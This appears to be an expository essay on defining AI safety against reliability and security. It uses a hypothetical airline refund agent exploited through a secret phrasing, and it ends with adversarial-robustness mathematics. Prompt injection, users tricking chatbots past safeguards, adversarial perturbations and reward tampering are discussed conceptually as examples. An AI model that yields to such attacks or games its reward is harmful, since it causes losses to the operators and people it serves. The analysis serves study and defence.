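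They also write that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Since they developed and teach the method, comparisons by outsiders would be stronger evidence. The Mars fault tree shows that an older method can find this kind of interaction. STPA also produces scenarios and constraints without probabilities, so the company would still need something like the one-in-500 estimate to decide which constraints are worth paying for.

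### When the specification is wrong

Leveson's argument depends heavily on judging failure by the written requirements. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues judge it differently in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). They treat reliability and safety as two of the attributes that make a computer system dependable. They define reliability as "continuity of correct service" and safety as the "absence of catastrophic consequences" for users and the environment. Under these definitions, a website that goes down every evening is unreliable but may be safe.

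Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between a fault, the error it causes inside the system, and the resulting failure that users see. For the Mars lander, the fault was the sentence missing from the specification, the error was the stored touchdown signal, and the failure was the engine shutdown. The shutdown counts as a failure even though the software matched its specification, because Avižienis and colleagues judge a system by whether it does what people intended. If the specification describes that intention badly, the fault is in the specification.

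Part of the dispute is therefore about words. Under the 2004 definitions, the lander's software isn't an example of reliable but unsafe software, because it didn't deliver correct service and so wasn't reliable. But the definitions wouldn't have helped anyone before the landing. Avižienis and colleagues accept that people may recognize such a failure only afterward, from its consequences. Until then, engineers can test only against the requirements they have, and the lander's software could have passed those tests every time. Leveson's warning about reliability figures therefore still holds.

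The taxonomy also includes malicious faults. Avižienis and colleagues sort faults by eight either/or questions, including whether the person responsible meant to cause harm. They consider 31 of the 256 possible combinations of answers likely. Malicious faults include viruses and attempts to break into a system from outside. An outside attack normally succeeds only if the system already has a vulnerability, which is itself a fault. Avižienis and colleagues compare this to physical interference that affects a device because it lacks shielding.

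The refund agent's secret phrasing exploits a vulnerability of this kind. A successful attack interrupts correct service, so it can also count as a reliability problem under the 2004 definitions.

Harm counts against safety only when it is very large, though. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure catastrophic when its harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of correct service. A canceled connection costs the airline $150, which is not much compared with the value of a refund. So someone could accept that attacks cause failures and still conclude that neither of the airline's large losses is a safety failure.

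*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) reviewed 92 incidents in a public database and found some malicious intent in only eight. Two of those eight had no human attacker, including one in which a video-game AI exploited a bug to overpower the players. The count is old and covers only reported incidents, so it is weak evidence of how common attacks are now.

### Whether a model can be safe by itself

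Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, applies Leveson's argument to AI in a reply to the first full International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote for governments in early 2025. The experts concluded that no existing method could reliably prevent models from producing even obviously unsafe outputs. Dobbe objects that they treated safety as the reliability of a model. He argues that a facial recognition model could become a better tool for persecuting a minority as it becomes more accurate.

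He concludes that nobody can call a model safe in isolation. Engineers have to derive safety requirements from the system and its use, then work out what the model must do. The file agent's rule about asking the owner makes sense only because the backup expires after 30 days. Someone who tested the model alone would have no reason to look for that problem.

Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because developers of such a model can't know all the systems it will become part of. For many safety-critical jobs he recommends simpler models or no AI at all. This is reasonable advice for a company choosing software to control a chemical plant, but it is less useful to a developer deciding what to improve in a model that thousands of companies already use.

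That developer can point out that some properties of a model, most obviously its resistance to attack, affect the risk in every system built on it. Suppose a better model cuts the success rate of an attack from 10% to 1% per attempt, and that attempts are independent. If a system locks an account after three attempts, the chance that the attacker succeeds at least once falls from about 27% to 3%. If the system allows 200 attempts, the chance falls only from nearly 100% to about 87%.

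So the model matters, but how much depends on the system. I don't think this refutes Leveson, who writes with Thomas that engineers must control individual components as well as their interactions. Dobbe also wants requirements for the model. But it does count against reading "no model is safe in isolation" as a reason not to test models. A company that builds on someone else's model can usually limit the number of attempts, but often only the developer can repair the model's weakness, and that repair helps every customer.

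### AI that simply doesn't work

A different objection is that attention to reliable but unsafe systems misses the more ordinary problem. Raji and colleagues argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that many AI harms come from systems that don't do what their makers promise. If a benefits office uses software that wrongly rejects every tenth valid application, the families who go without money need software that works rather than a theory of component interactions.

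This is compatible with Leveson's conclusion, since reliability could prevent most harm in practice without being sufficient for safety. Dobbe himself calls the reliability of AI models "a gaping open issue". Rabanser and colleagues, who treat safety as one dimension of reliability, also have a point if most of the damage comes from agents that fail at their tasks. The logical argument can't establish how much of the damage comes from such failures.

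The objection is strongest where protecting people is the system's main job. Leveson notes that safety is part of the mission in health care and air traffic control, whereas in a chemical plant it is a constraint. If a program that looks for tumors misses one in five, its unreliability is the danger, and a hospital should ask about the miss rate first. The airline would learn much less from its rate of ordinary failures, because they caused only about 4% of its losses in the month of the attack.

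## Whether attacks belong inside the definition of safety

The fraudster took $80,000 from the airline by exploiting a flaw in the refund agent's own behavior. AI researchers disagree about whether to call such a loss a safety failure. Some reserve the word "safety" for harm that nobody meant to cause and treat intentional harm as a security problem. Others count any harm an AI system does as a safety failure, even if an attacker provoked it. The choice matters because governments, funders and companies often assign safety and security to different people.

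### Definitions from 2016 to 2024

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) leaves attackers out of its account of accidents, which it traces to how people design and train AI systems. The designer may have written the wrong objective, or may be unable to check the system's behavior often enough. The system may also learn from poor data or do something dangerous while experimenting. Security appears near the end of the paper, in a list of related problems that includes privacy and fairness. A footnote distinguishes security problems, such as a criminal fooling someone's legitimate face recognition system, from abuse, such as a criminal training an AI system to break into websites.

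"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left out topics such as security to limit its research agenda, but it said they were likely to overlap with its own. The overlap is clearest for distributional shift, where a system meets inputs unlike those it trained on. A cleaning robot that learned its methods in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. An attacker who presents the robot with something unfamiliar may cause the same kind of failure.

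*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) includes side effects and adversaries in one set of tests. Each test is a small simulated grid in which a program moves around and collects points. The program sees its reward, but only the researchers see a separate performance score, which also reflects safety.

In the side-effects world, a box blocks the shortest path to the goal. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the test, reports scores for two routes. A program that pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can move it again, earns a reward of 45 but a performance score of 35. One that takes a detour and pushes the box sideways gets 43 on both. Someone who looked only at the reward would therefore prefer the harmful route.

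In another world, an opponent tries to guess where the program will look for a reward and hides the reward somewhere else. Leike and colleagues treat this as a robustness problem, because the reward is right but difficult conditions can still make the program do badly. They treat the box as a specification problem, because the reward leaves out something the designer wants. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) keeps this division when it applies the tests to language models. By the same division, the refund agent's canceled connections are a specification problem and its false refunds are a robustness problem, and both belong to safety.

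Hendrycks and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, made the inclusion explicit. ("ML" is machine learning, the training of programs on data.) They define safety research as work that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term risks and on rare events with large consequences. Their agenda has four parts:

- robustness, or withstanding hazards
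- monitoring, or identifying them
- alignment, or steering the system
- systemic safety, or reducing hazards in the system's wider setting

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), robustness means resilience to adversaries as well as to unfamiliar situations, and monitoring includes detecting malicious use.

"More beneficial" is extremely broad, since a cheaper translation program would also qualify. Most of the narrowing comes from the emphasis on rare events, which is also a good reason to include attackers. An attacker can use the refund agent's secret phrasing every day, even though it hardly ever turns up by chance.

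Corrêa and Mönig (2024), in *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, start from the 2016 idea of an accident but reach a different conclusion. They write that safety is mainly about avoiding unintended harm, which takes two main forms. Side effects are bad results that the designers didn't foresee, such as addiction caused by a recommendation system. Vulnerabilities are harmful behaviors that an adversary can cause.

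Harm that an adversary wants is "unintended" only if the intention that counts is the designer's. For example, when a fraudster gets an airline to pay false refunds, the harm is unintended because the airline didn't mean to pay them, even though the fraudster planned every one. Much of the disagreement about attacks arises because people who define safety as avoiding unintended harm can have different people's intentions in mind.

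Corrêa and Mönig exclude deliberate harmful uses of AI from their definition of AI safety, arguing that such uses need only a ban. This boundary is awkward because their own example of a vulnerability, someone hacking into an AI system to do something illegal, is also a deliberate harmful use.

### The case for separate definitions

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose separating AI safety from AI security by intent. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A medical program has a safety problem if it misreads an X-ray because of a smudge on the image, and a security problem if someone has tampered with its training data to produce wrong diagnoses.

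Their main argument is that accidents and enemies call for different tools, and they illustrate it with a message from Alice to Bob. Suppose Alice sends Bob the amount 400 with a checksum, a short number computed from the message. In a very simple version, the checksum is the sum of the digits, which is 4. If noise on the line turns the amount into 900, Bob's digits add up to 9 instead of 4, so he asks her to send the message again.

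The checksum is useless against an adversary, Eve, who can change the amount to 900 and the checksum to 9. Real checksums are more complicated, but anyone who knows the method can compute them, so even a longer one wouldn't stop Eve. Alice needs a message authentication code, which she computes from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob have. Without the key, Eve can't produce a code that fits the altered amount.

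The example shows that success against noise is no evidence of success against an enemy, but it is less convincing as an argument for two definitions. Bob wants to know whether the amount is right, whoever or whatever changed it, and an authentication code will also reveal nearly all random errors. However, with an authentication code he can only reject a damaged message, while some codes designed for noise let him repair it. A bank would probably want both, and someone there has to look at the whole transfer to decide that.

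Lin and colleagues also expect practical benefits. Funders could direct money to particular kinds of risk, and regulators could write separate rules for testing before release and for cybersecurity. These are sensible reasons for a division of labor, but the benefits depend on people being able to sort problems correctly, and Lin and colleagues describe many that involve both safety and security. A hijacked car can crash, so a security breach becomes a safety failure. A language model that follows its inputs too readily has a safety flaw that an attacker can exploit through prompt injection. An emergency shutdown switch protects people only if an intruder can't disable it.

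Changes that help with one kind of problem can also make the other worse. Lin and colleagues give the example of openness about how a model works, which helps engineers find faults but may show attackers the model's weaknesses. A safety team and a security team that decided separately how open to be could easily reach opposite answers.

A later survey, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), adopts Lin and colleagues' definition of safety word for word. It lists prompt injection as a security threat but later discusses it at length under "Safety and Robustness". The survey groups safety with robustness because the two share defenses, such as limits on what an agent may do. Engineers who organize their work by defense will often divide it differently than they would by intent.

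### The case for handling both together

In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) define safety as protecting the surroundings from the system, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. They don't insist that everyone use these definitions, only that anyone managing the risks of AI cover both.

This line has an advantage over one based on intent because the two labels can apply to different stages of the same event, so nobody has to choose between them. Security fails when the fraudster's phrasing makes the refund agent misbehave, and safety also fails if the airline loses money as a result.

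A breach can also cause no harm outside the system. Some critics dismiss attacks that get a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb, because the instructions are too naive to work. Qi and colleagues reply that the safeguard has still failed, and that more capable models will probably give better instructions. Researchers can therefore learn how to protect safeguards before much depends on them.

The distinction between the system and its surroundings isn't perfectly clear either. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues count damage to things people value, including the AI system itself, as a safety matter in their handbook entry *Safety and Robustness*. A delivery robot that drives into a canal has had an accident by most people's standards, even if nobody is harmed. They also write that protecting the environment from a system requires protecting the system from its environment.

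#### Attacks that nobody is responsible for

The most practical argument for treating attacks and accidents together is that groups may otherwise misunderstand each other. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who call for "AI safety" regulation and assume the term includes attacks. Lawmakers who are used to a narrower meaning then write rules about accidents only. As a result, no one is responsible for attacks, even though no one decided to leave them out.

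Medical device manufacturers in the United States already had to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity as well. A 2022 law made this a requirement. This is decent evidence that a general duty to manage safety doesn't reliably cover attacks, although it comes from outside AI.

Research funding gives a milder example. The US National Science Foundation explicitly excluded work on securing systems against adversaries from its program on safe learning systems. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, a military research funder, was already paying for such work under another program. Such an exclusion does little harm as long as someone has checked that another program covers the excluded work.

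Translation adds to the difficulty because Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both safety and security (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*). In nuclear negotiations, the United States often found it easier to share safety techniques than security techniques, because information about security could reveal weaknesses in its own systems. Governments negotiating about AI could agree to the same phrase but mean different things by it.

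Qi and colleagues also searched a 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama language models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. They take this as a sign that developers neglect attacks. Word counts are weak evidence of that, since a developer may discuss attacks as part of safety, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

#### Safeguards that fail under attack but still prevent accidents

Qi and colleagues argue that a safeguard may still prevent accidents after someone has found a way around it, although people often call it worthless at that point. For example, a developer might train a chatbot not to produce abusive language. A determined user may get past the training with an elaborate trick, but a teenager asking for homework help won't use tricks and is less likely to see abuse than before.

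They cite experiments from 2019 in which a defense for image-recognition software failed against attackers but still made the software considerably better at handling ordinary image damage. The same may be true of watermarks, hidden patterns that identify text or pictures as the work of an AI system. A propagandist can often remove a watermark, for instance by rewording the text. Most people never try, so the watermark can still help readers recognize ordinary AI-generated material.

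The value of an imperfect safeguard depends on where the losses come from. A filter that recognizes only the exact secret phrasing will stop the accidental false refunds, which cost the airline an average of $40 a month, but the fraudster will change a word or two and still take $80,000. An imperfect safeguard is much more useful for a chatbot with millions of honest users.

A company that cares only about attackers may reject a cheap measure that prevents most accidents, while a company that cares only about accidents may treat the same measure as proof that its product is safe. Reporting results separately for honest users and attackers would help with both mistakes, and a company can do so even if it uses the word "safety" to cover both accidents and attacks.

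### Three hard cases for the intent test

A test based on intent works well when a professional criminal attacks a system or a sensor breaks. Other cases are less clear.

A curious passenger reads about the secret phrasing on a forum and types it in to see what happens. The agent pays her $400. Her input is adversarial because she chose the words knowing they make the agent misbehave, but she wasn't trying to steal anything. Qi and colleagues recognize this kind of gray area and mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed publicly in 2016, as an example of what casual users can cause. Lin and colleagues define an adversary as someone who seeks to cause harm, disrupt operations or achieve "unauthorized objectives", which would include many ordinary users if curiosity counts as such an objective. Otherwise, the same payment is a safety failure when she triggers it and a security failure when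 the next person does so for the money.

Suppose the airline let its agent pay repeat refunds without anyone's approval, and the fraudster exploited this. The design was already poor, because an honest passenger who submitted a claim twice could also have received too much. Lin and colleagues would call the missing approval a safety flaw that created a security risk. This is a fair description of what happened, but it isn't much help to an engineer who finds the flaw before anyone exploits it and needs to know which team should fix it, because there is no attacker yet whose intent could be considered.

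Calling a failure an attack can also affect who is liable for it. Qi and colleagues note that a company that released a model with no safeguards could be liable in the United States for the resulting harm. If a company followed best practice and users broke through its safeguards, a court might decide that the users, not the company, caused the harm. The law is unsettled, but developers have an obvious interest in describing failures as attacks.

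A user asks a language model for a convincing fraudulent email, and the model writes one. The result isn't an accident in the ordinary sense, because the user meant harm. It also falls outside Lin and colleagues' definition of security, which requires an attack on the model's data, algorithms or operations. Yet their summary of chatbot risks covers the problem under both headings, with "avoiding generation of inherently harmful instructions" under safety and preventing deliberate misuse under security. Amodei and colleagues would probably call the email abuse, and Corrêa and Mönig would leave it out of their definition of safety.

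Qi and colleagues give a clearer answer in this case. Malicious use conflicts directly with safety because the system helps to harm people outside it, so training the model to refuse is a safety measure. If the user then gets the email by tricking the model, the refusal needed better protection, which is a matter of security.

The table compares three ways of classifying these cases and adds a fourth case, in which an intruder has copied a model's files but not yet used them. The last column uses the broad sense of safety, in which the cause of a harm doesn't matter.

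| Case | By intent | By what needs protection | By harm, whatever the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A curious user triggers a false refund | Unclear | Security, then safety | Safety |
| A fraudster exploits the missing approval | Security | Security, then safety | Safety |
| A model writes a fraudulent email on request | Unclear | Safety | Safety |
| An intruder copies a model's files | Security | Security | A hazard, but no harm yet |

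The broad sense gives the simplest answers, partly because it requires less information, but it doesn't help an investigator decide what to do next. After the false refunds, the airline still has to find out whether someone is using the phrasing deliberately, because if so the losses will continue and probably grow. Intent is useful to know at that stage, even if it is a poor way to decide whether the agent was safe.

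### How researchers use the word

None of these arguments shows what most researchers mean by safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) studied that question in *AI Safety for Everyone* by reviewing the literature. They found 2,666 papers by searching two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research on November 1, 2023, and another 117 by following citations, starting from 11 influential works. They kept 383 after removing papers that were off topic, too specialized or not clearly motivated by safety.

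They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, such as mislabeled training data. Lack of monitoring comes next, followed by badly specified systems, weak control over a system's behavior and unsafe exploration. Adversarial attacks rank sixth, ahead of changing conditions and "undesirable behavior", which includes programs that tamper with their own rewards. In a separate analysis of which words occur together in titles and abstracts, attacks and defenses form one of four clusters.

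Research on attacks is an established part of the safety literature but not the largest part, though the way Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers made this result more likely. They looked for papers on AI or machine learning that used a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Many papers on attacks use "robust" in their titles, so they could enter the sample without calling their subject safety. The requirement that a paper's motivation include safe AI reduces this problem, but the reviewers had to judge for themselves whether a paper met it. The search also did not include "security", so it could miss papers on attacks that use only that word.

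The review acknowledges other limits. It mostly leaves out preprints, company research and the online forums where some safety researchers publish, and it stops before most of the work on language model agents. It is much more reliable evidence of the breadth of safety research than of the exact share that concerns attacks today.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025) records a more direct discussion. In February 2025, researchers funded by the NSF program on safe learning systems met others at the University of Pennsylvania, and one working group tried to define safety. Its members found no single definition and sorted their answers into three groups:

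- **Safety with respect to system states.** The system stays out of conditions that engineers have marked as dangerous. For example, a self-driving car never exceeds the speed limit.
- **Safety with respect to adversaries.** The system withstands deliberate disturbance, often under a stated model of the attack.
- **Safety with respect to people.** Those who use the system or live with it can understand its behavior and limits. Under this heading, a correct prediction made for the wrong reasons counts as unsafe.

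The program's funding rules had excluded research on adversaries, but the workshop counted resistance to adversaries as one sense of safety. This was partly because the organizers had invited people from other fields and set up a separate group on attacks and defenses. Still, it shows that researchers working under a narrow funding definition were willing to discuss a wider one.

The participants did agree that safety depends on context. A robot spilling water is less of a problem in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. That makes a universal list of safe behaviors unlikely, whether or not the list covers attacks.

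### Whether the concept has become too wide

Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the meaning of "safety" has been expanding. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to widen over time. "Bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It later spread horizontally to new kinds of behavior, such as online abuse between adults, and vertically to milder acts, such as a single unkind remark not intended as bullying.

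Fearnley and Habli start from a common definition in safety engineering: freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They call it horizontal creep when safety is extended to systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software, and to existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilization. They call it vertical creep when safety includes emotional well-being, because engineers used to consider only severe psychological injury.

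Attacks are not among the additions they trace. Their baseline limits the kinds of harm that count but not the causes, so a car crash is a safety matter whether a worn brake or a hacker caused it. Including attacks therefore needn't widen the concept in their sense. It would if "attack" also covered breaches that harm nobody's health or property, such as the theft of a secret prompt.

They see two benefits in the wider concept. Risk assessors consider more of the ways a system can do damage, including ways that interact. Developers also have to state more clearly which harms they mean when they write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case for the refund agent would have to state whether it covers fraud, so a reader would know if it didn't.

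A broad definition of safety causes disputes within the field and makes the term less meaningful. John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, complained in 2023 that an international declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". If every drawback of software is a safety issue, a safety team has no way to choose its work. Fearnley and Habli also warn of "safetywashing", in which a company presents a general improvement in its model as progress on safety. The airline would be doing this if it advertised a rise in its agent's success rate from 99.5% to 99.9% as a safety improvement while the false refunds continued.

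Fearnley and Habli don't decide whether the expansion is good or bad overall. Their examples, chosen from papers, laws and official statements, show that some people use the wider meaning but not how many. The amount of creep they find also depends on the definition they start from, which they acknowledge is a dominant one in safety engineering but not the only one. Someone who started from a definition that counts any unacceptable loss, as Leveson's does, would find less creep.

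Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They recognize that many people in the field use the term differently, either focusing on catastrophes from future systems or treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Their argument is about which concept would be best to have, so a survey of current usage couldn't refute it.

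Their account defines a field of research, whereas Lin and colleagues define a property of a system, so the two don't conflict at every point. Under their account, work can count as AI safety whether or not the harm it addresses is intentional. Work on prompt injection belongs to AI safety if it aims to stop an AI system from harming people, even if the researcher works in a security department. Protecting a company's model from theft belongs only if the purpose is to prevent harm, not just to protect the company's income.

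Critics usually object that such a broad field can't set priorities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think people should judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, without ruling some out by definition. The airline would then compare a block on repeat refunds with a check on connecting flights by cost and by the losses each would prevent. The losses prevented by the refund block are harder to estimate, because they depend on how often someone will attack, and past traffic may contain no attacks.

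## What the mathematics shows about average error, worst-case error and side effects

Past failures are a poor predictor of an attacker's success, so researchers define a separate error rate for the attacker's best attempt and study how it relates to the ordinary error rate. Neither rate includes side effects, which researchers try to measure separately.

### Two error rates

Suppose a model receives an input $x$, such as a photo of a road sign stored as a long list of brightness numbers, and gives the answer $f(x)$. The right answer is $y$. Reliability on typical inputs is one minus the probability of failure:

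$$\text{reliability} = 1-\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x)\neq y\big]$$

$D$ is the distribution of inputs the model receives in ordinary use, paired with their correct answers, and $(x,y)\sim D$ means that the pair $(x,y)$ is drawn at random from $D$. A model that misreads one sign in 100 has a reliability of 0.99.

Attack resistance is the same quantity after an attacker has added a change $\delta$ to the input, choosing the most damaging one from an allowed set $S$:

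$$\text{attack resistance} = 1-\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x+\delta)\neq y \text{ for some } \delta\in S\big]$$

The set $S$ of allowed changes expresses part of the threat model mathematically. It might contain every change that alters each brightness value by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too little to turn a picture of a stop sign into a picture of anything else. An input counts as a failure if even one allowed change produces a wrong answer. Papers usually call the two quantities standard accuracy and robust accuracy.

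Attack resistance can't exceed reliability if the attacker can leave the input unchanged, but it can be far lower. For example, suppose a scale reports whole grams and a model sorts its readings into light and heavy. The model is right for every whole number and wrong for any reading that ends in .01. Its reliability is 100% because the scale never produces such readings. An attacker who can add a hundredth of a gram to each reading makes the model fail every time, so its attack resistance is zero. An average error rate therefore doesn't limit the worst case unless someone also knows where the errors are.

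Attack resistance is partly an average, because the attacker chooses the change but the starting input is random. If a model's attack resistance is 95%, about one starting photo in 20 can be attacked successfully, and an attacker who can pick the photo only has to find one of those.

### Training against the worst change

A standard method for making models more resistant is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs that they have altered to fool it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal as a contest between a developer and an attacker:

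$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. $L$ is the loss, which scores how bad an answer is and also reflects how confident the model was. In the innermost part of the formula, the attacker picks the allowed change to each input that gives the highest loss. $\mathbb{E}$ averages those losses over typical inputs, and the developer picks the parameters that make the average as small as possible.

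For example, one set of parameters might give an average loss of 0.1 on unaltered photos and 2.0 after the worst allowed changes, while another gives 0.3 and 0.5. Of the two, ordinary training would yield the first set and adversarial training the second.

Finding the worst change exactly is usually too hard, so developers search for a bad one. They start from a random allowed change and nudge each brightness value in the direction that raises the loss. If the resulting change isn't allowed, they replace it with the nearest one that is. After several rounds, they train the model on the altered photo with its correct answer, then attack the updated model again.

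If the loss is small for every change in $S$, no allowed attack works. This guarantee depends on having found the true maximum, so a test with a weak search can overstate a model's resistance. Mądry and colleagues started their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the worst losses were all similar, without extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that attackers who use the same kind of information won't do much better, but acknowledged that a few isolated, much worse changes could exist.

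### How close the nearest error is

The model that sorts weights had errors right beside every typical input, which may look contrived. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that something similar is normal for image software. They start from an image that a model gets right and change each brightness number by a separate random amount, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. They write $\mu$ for the share of these noisy copies that the model gets wrong.

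Every image is a point in a space with one dimension for each brightness number, and the decision boundary separates the points where the model gives one answer from those where it gives another. If the boundary is flat, the distance $d$ from the original image to the nearest error is

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

$\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse function. Since 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.233 away.

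A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Adding noise with $\sigma=0.1$ to each number typically moves the image a distance of $0.1\times\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 38.8. So the model correctly handles 99% of random changes of length 38.8, but some change about 167 times shorter makes it fail.

This happens because random noise spreads over all 150,528 directions. It typically moves the image only about 0.1 in the direction that leads straight to the boundary. The boundary is 0.233 away, so the noise crosses it one time in 100. An attacker who puts the whole change into that direction needs a length of only 0.233. Ford and colleagues found that even changes of length 5 are almost impossible to see in images of roughly this size.

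Lowering the error rate helps surprisingly little. The table uses the same formula with $\sigma=0.1$.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.233 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.309 |
| 1 in 3.5 million | 0.5 |
| 7.6 in $10^{24}$ | 1.0 |

Cutting the error rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, moves the boundary only a third farther away. To move it to a distance of 1, the developer would need an error rate too low for any ordinary test to confirm. Even checking a billion noisy copies a second, a tester would expect to wait about four million years to find one mistake.

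The boundaries of real neural networks aren't flat, so the formula is only an approximation for them. Ford and colleagues compared it with the closest errors they could find for several networks. Most images fell near the predicted line, but the formula can be badly off for a particular image. For one picture of a panda, it predicted an error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at a particular wrong answer found one at 0.189, and an attack that accepted any wrong answer found one at 0.024.

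A related result holds for a boundary of any shape, though it applies to the noisy copies and not to the original. For any model with an error rate of at least $\mu$ in the noise, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. With an error rate of 1% and $\sigma=0.1$, at least half lie within 0.233 of an error. A flat boundary is the best case, since any other shape with the same error rate puts errors at least as close to the typical noisy copy.

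These results concern mistakes on noisy images, which differ from mistakes on clean ones. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied an artificial vision task with a known boundary between the classes. With practically unlimited training data, the network's ordinary mistakes were mostly on ambiguous images near that boundary, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the attacker could use only images that might naturally occur in the task, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared. A model's ordinary mistakes are therefore a poor guide to the errors an attacker will find.

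Ford and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a defense also test it on noisy inputs, which is much easier than finding the worst change. Several published defenses that later attacks had defeated showed no improvement on noisy inputs either, so this test would have exposed their weakness. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A model can also resist small attacks but handle noise poorly. One such model, adversarially trained to recognize handwritten digits, got only 78.2% of noisy digits right, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model.

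A network trained to resist the allowed changes may not resist other kinds of change. When Ford and colleagues sharply altered the contrast of a set of small photos, an ordinary network was 85.7% accurate and an adversarially trained one was 55.3% accurate. The adversarially trained network was more robust as the min-max formula defines it, but it was less robust to a change that a badly adjusted camera could cause.

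### Whether attack resistance costs accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task on which no model can have both low average error and low worst-case error.

Each input in the task has one strong clue and many weak ones. The right answer is either +1 or −1, and the strong clue equals it 95% of the time. Each weak clue is mostly noise with a slight lean toward the right answer. For example, with 10,000 weak clues, the lean might be 0.03 and the noise might have a standard deviation of 1. A single weak clue is nearly useless, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time.

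An attacker who can shift every number by 0.06 turns each lean of 0.03 into a lean of 0.03 the other way. The average of the weak clues now points the wrong way 99.9% of the time, while the strong clue has hardly moved. Tsipras and colleagues prove that for any model whatsoever,

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

where $p$ is how often the strong clue is right and $e$ is the ordinary error rate. With $p=0.95$ the fraction equals 19, so a model with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

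The 19% comes from how the model handles conflicts between clues. The strong clue is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs, where the model must follow the weak clues to be right. If all its errors fall on those inputs and make up 1% of all inputs, it follows the strong clue in one conflict out of five. The attacker then creates conflicts in the other 95% of inputs by reversing the weak clues. The model is right on these only if it follows the strong clue, which it again does one time in five, and a fifth of 95% is 19%.

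A model that uses only the strong clue gets 95% on both ordinary and robust accuracy. If its developer uses the weak clues to raise ordinary accuracy to 96%, robust accuracy can be at most 76%, and at 99% ordinary accuracy it can be at most 19%. A chart of ordinary accuracy alone would show only the improvement.

#### Evidence from real images

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence on whether real tasks resemble this one. It reports the distance between the closest images with different labels in four standard datasets, where distance is the largest difference in any single brightness value. In CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos of animals and vehicles, the closest such pair of training images differed by 0.212, while experiments usually let an attacker change each value by at most 0.031. Excluding a few duplicates and very noisy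 images, the smallest distance in each of the four datasets was between three and 36 times the usual limit.

Such a gap lets a model have both kinds of accuracy. If images of different classes are always at least 0.2 apart, a model can assign every image to the class that contains the nearest possible example. An attacker who moves a photo of a cat by less than 0.1 leaves it closer to the cats than to any other class, so the model still classifies it correctly. The two results can both be true because the task that Tsipras and colleagues built has no such gap. Its strong clue is sometimes wrong and its noise has no upper limit, so inputs with different right answers can be almost identical.

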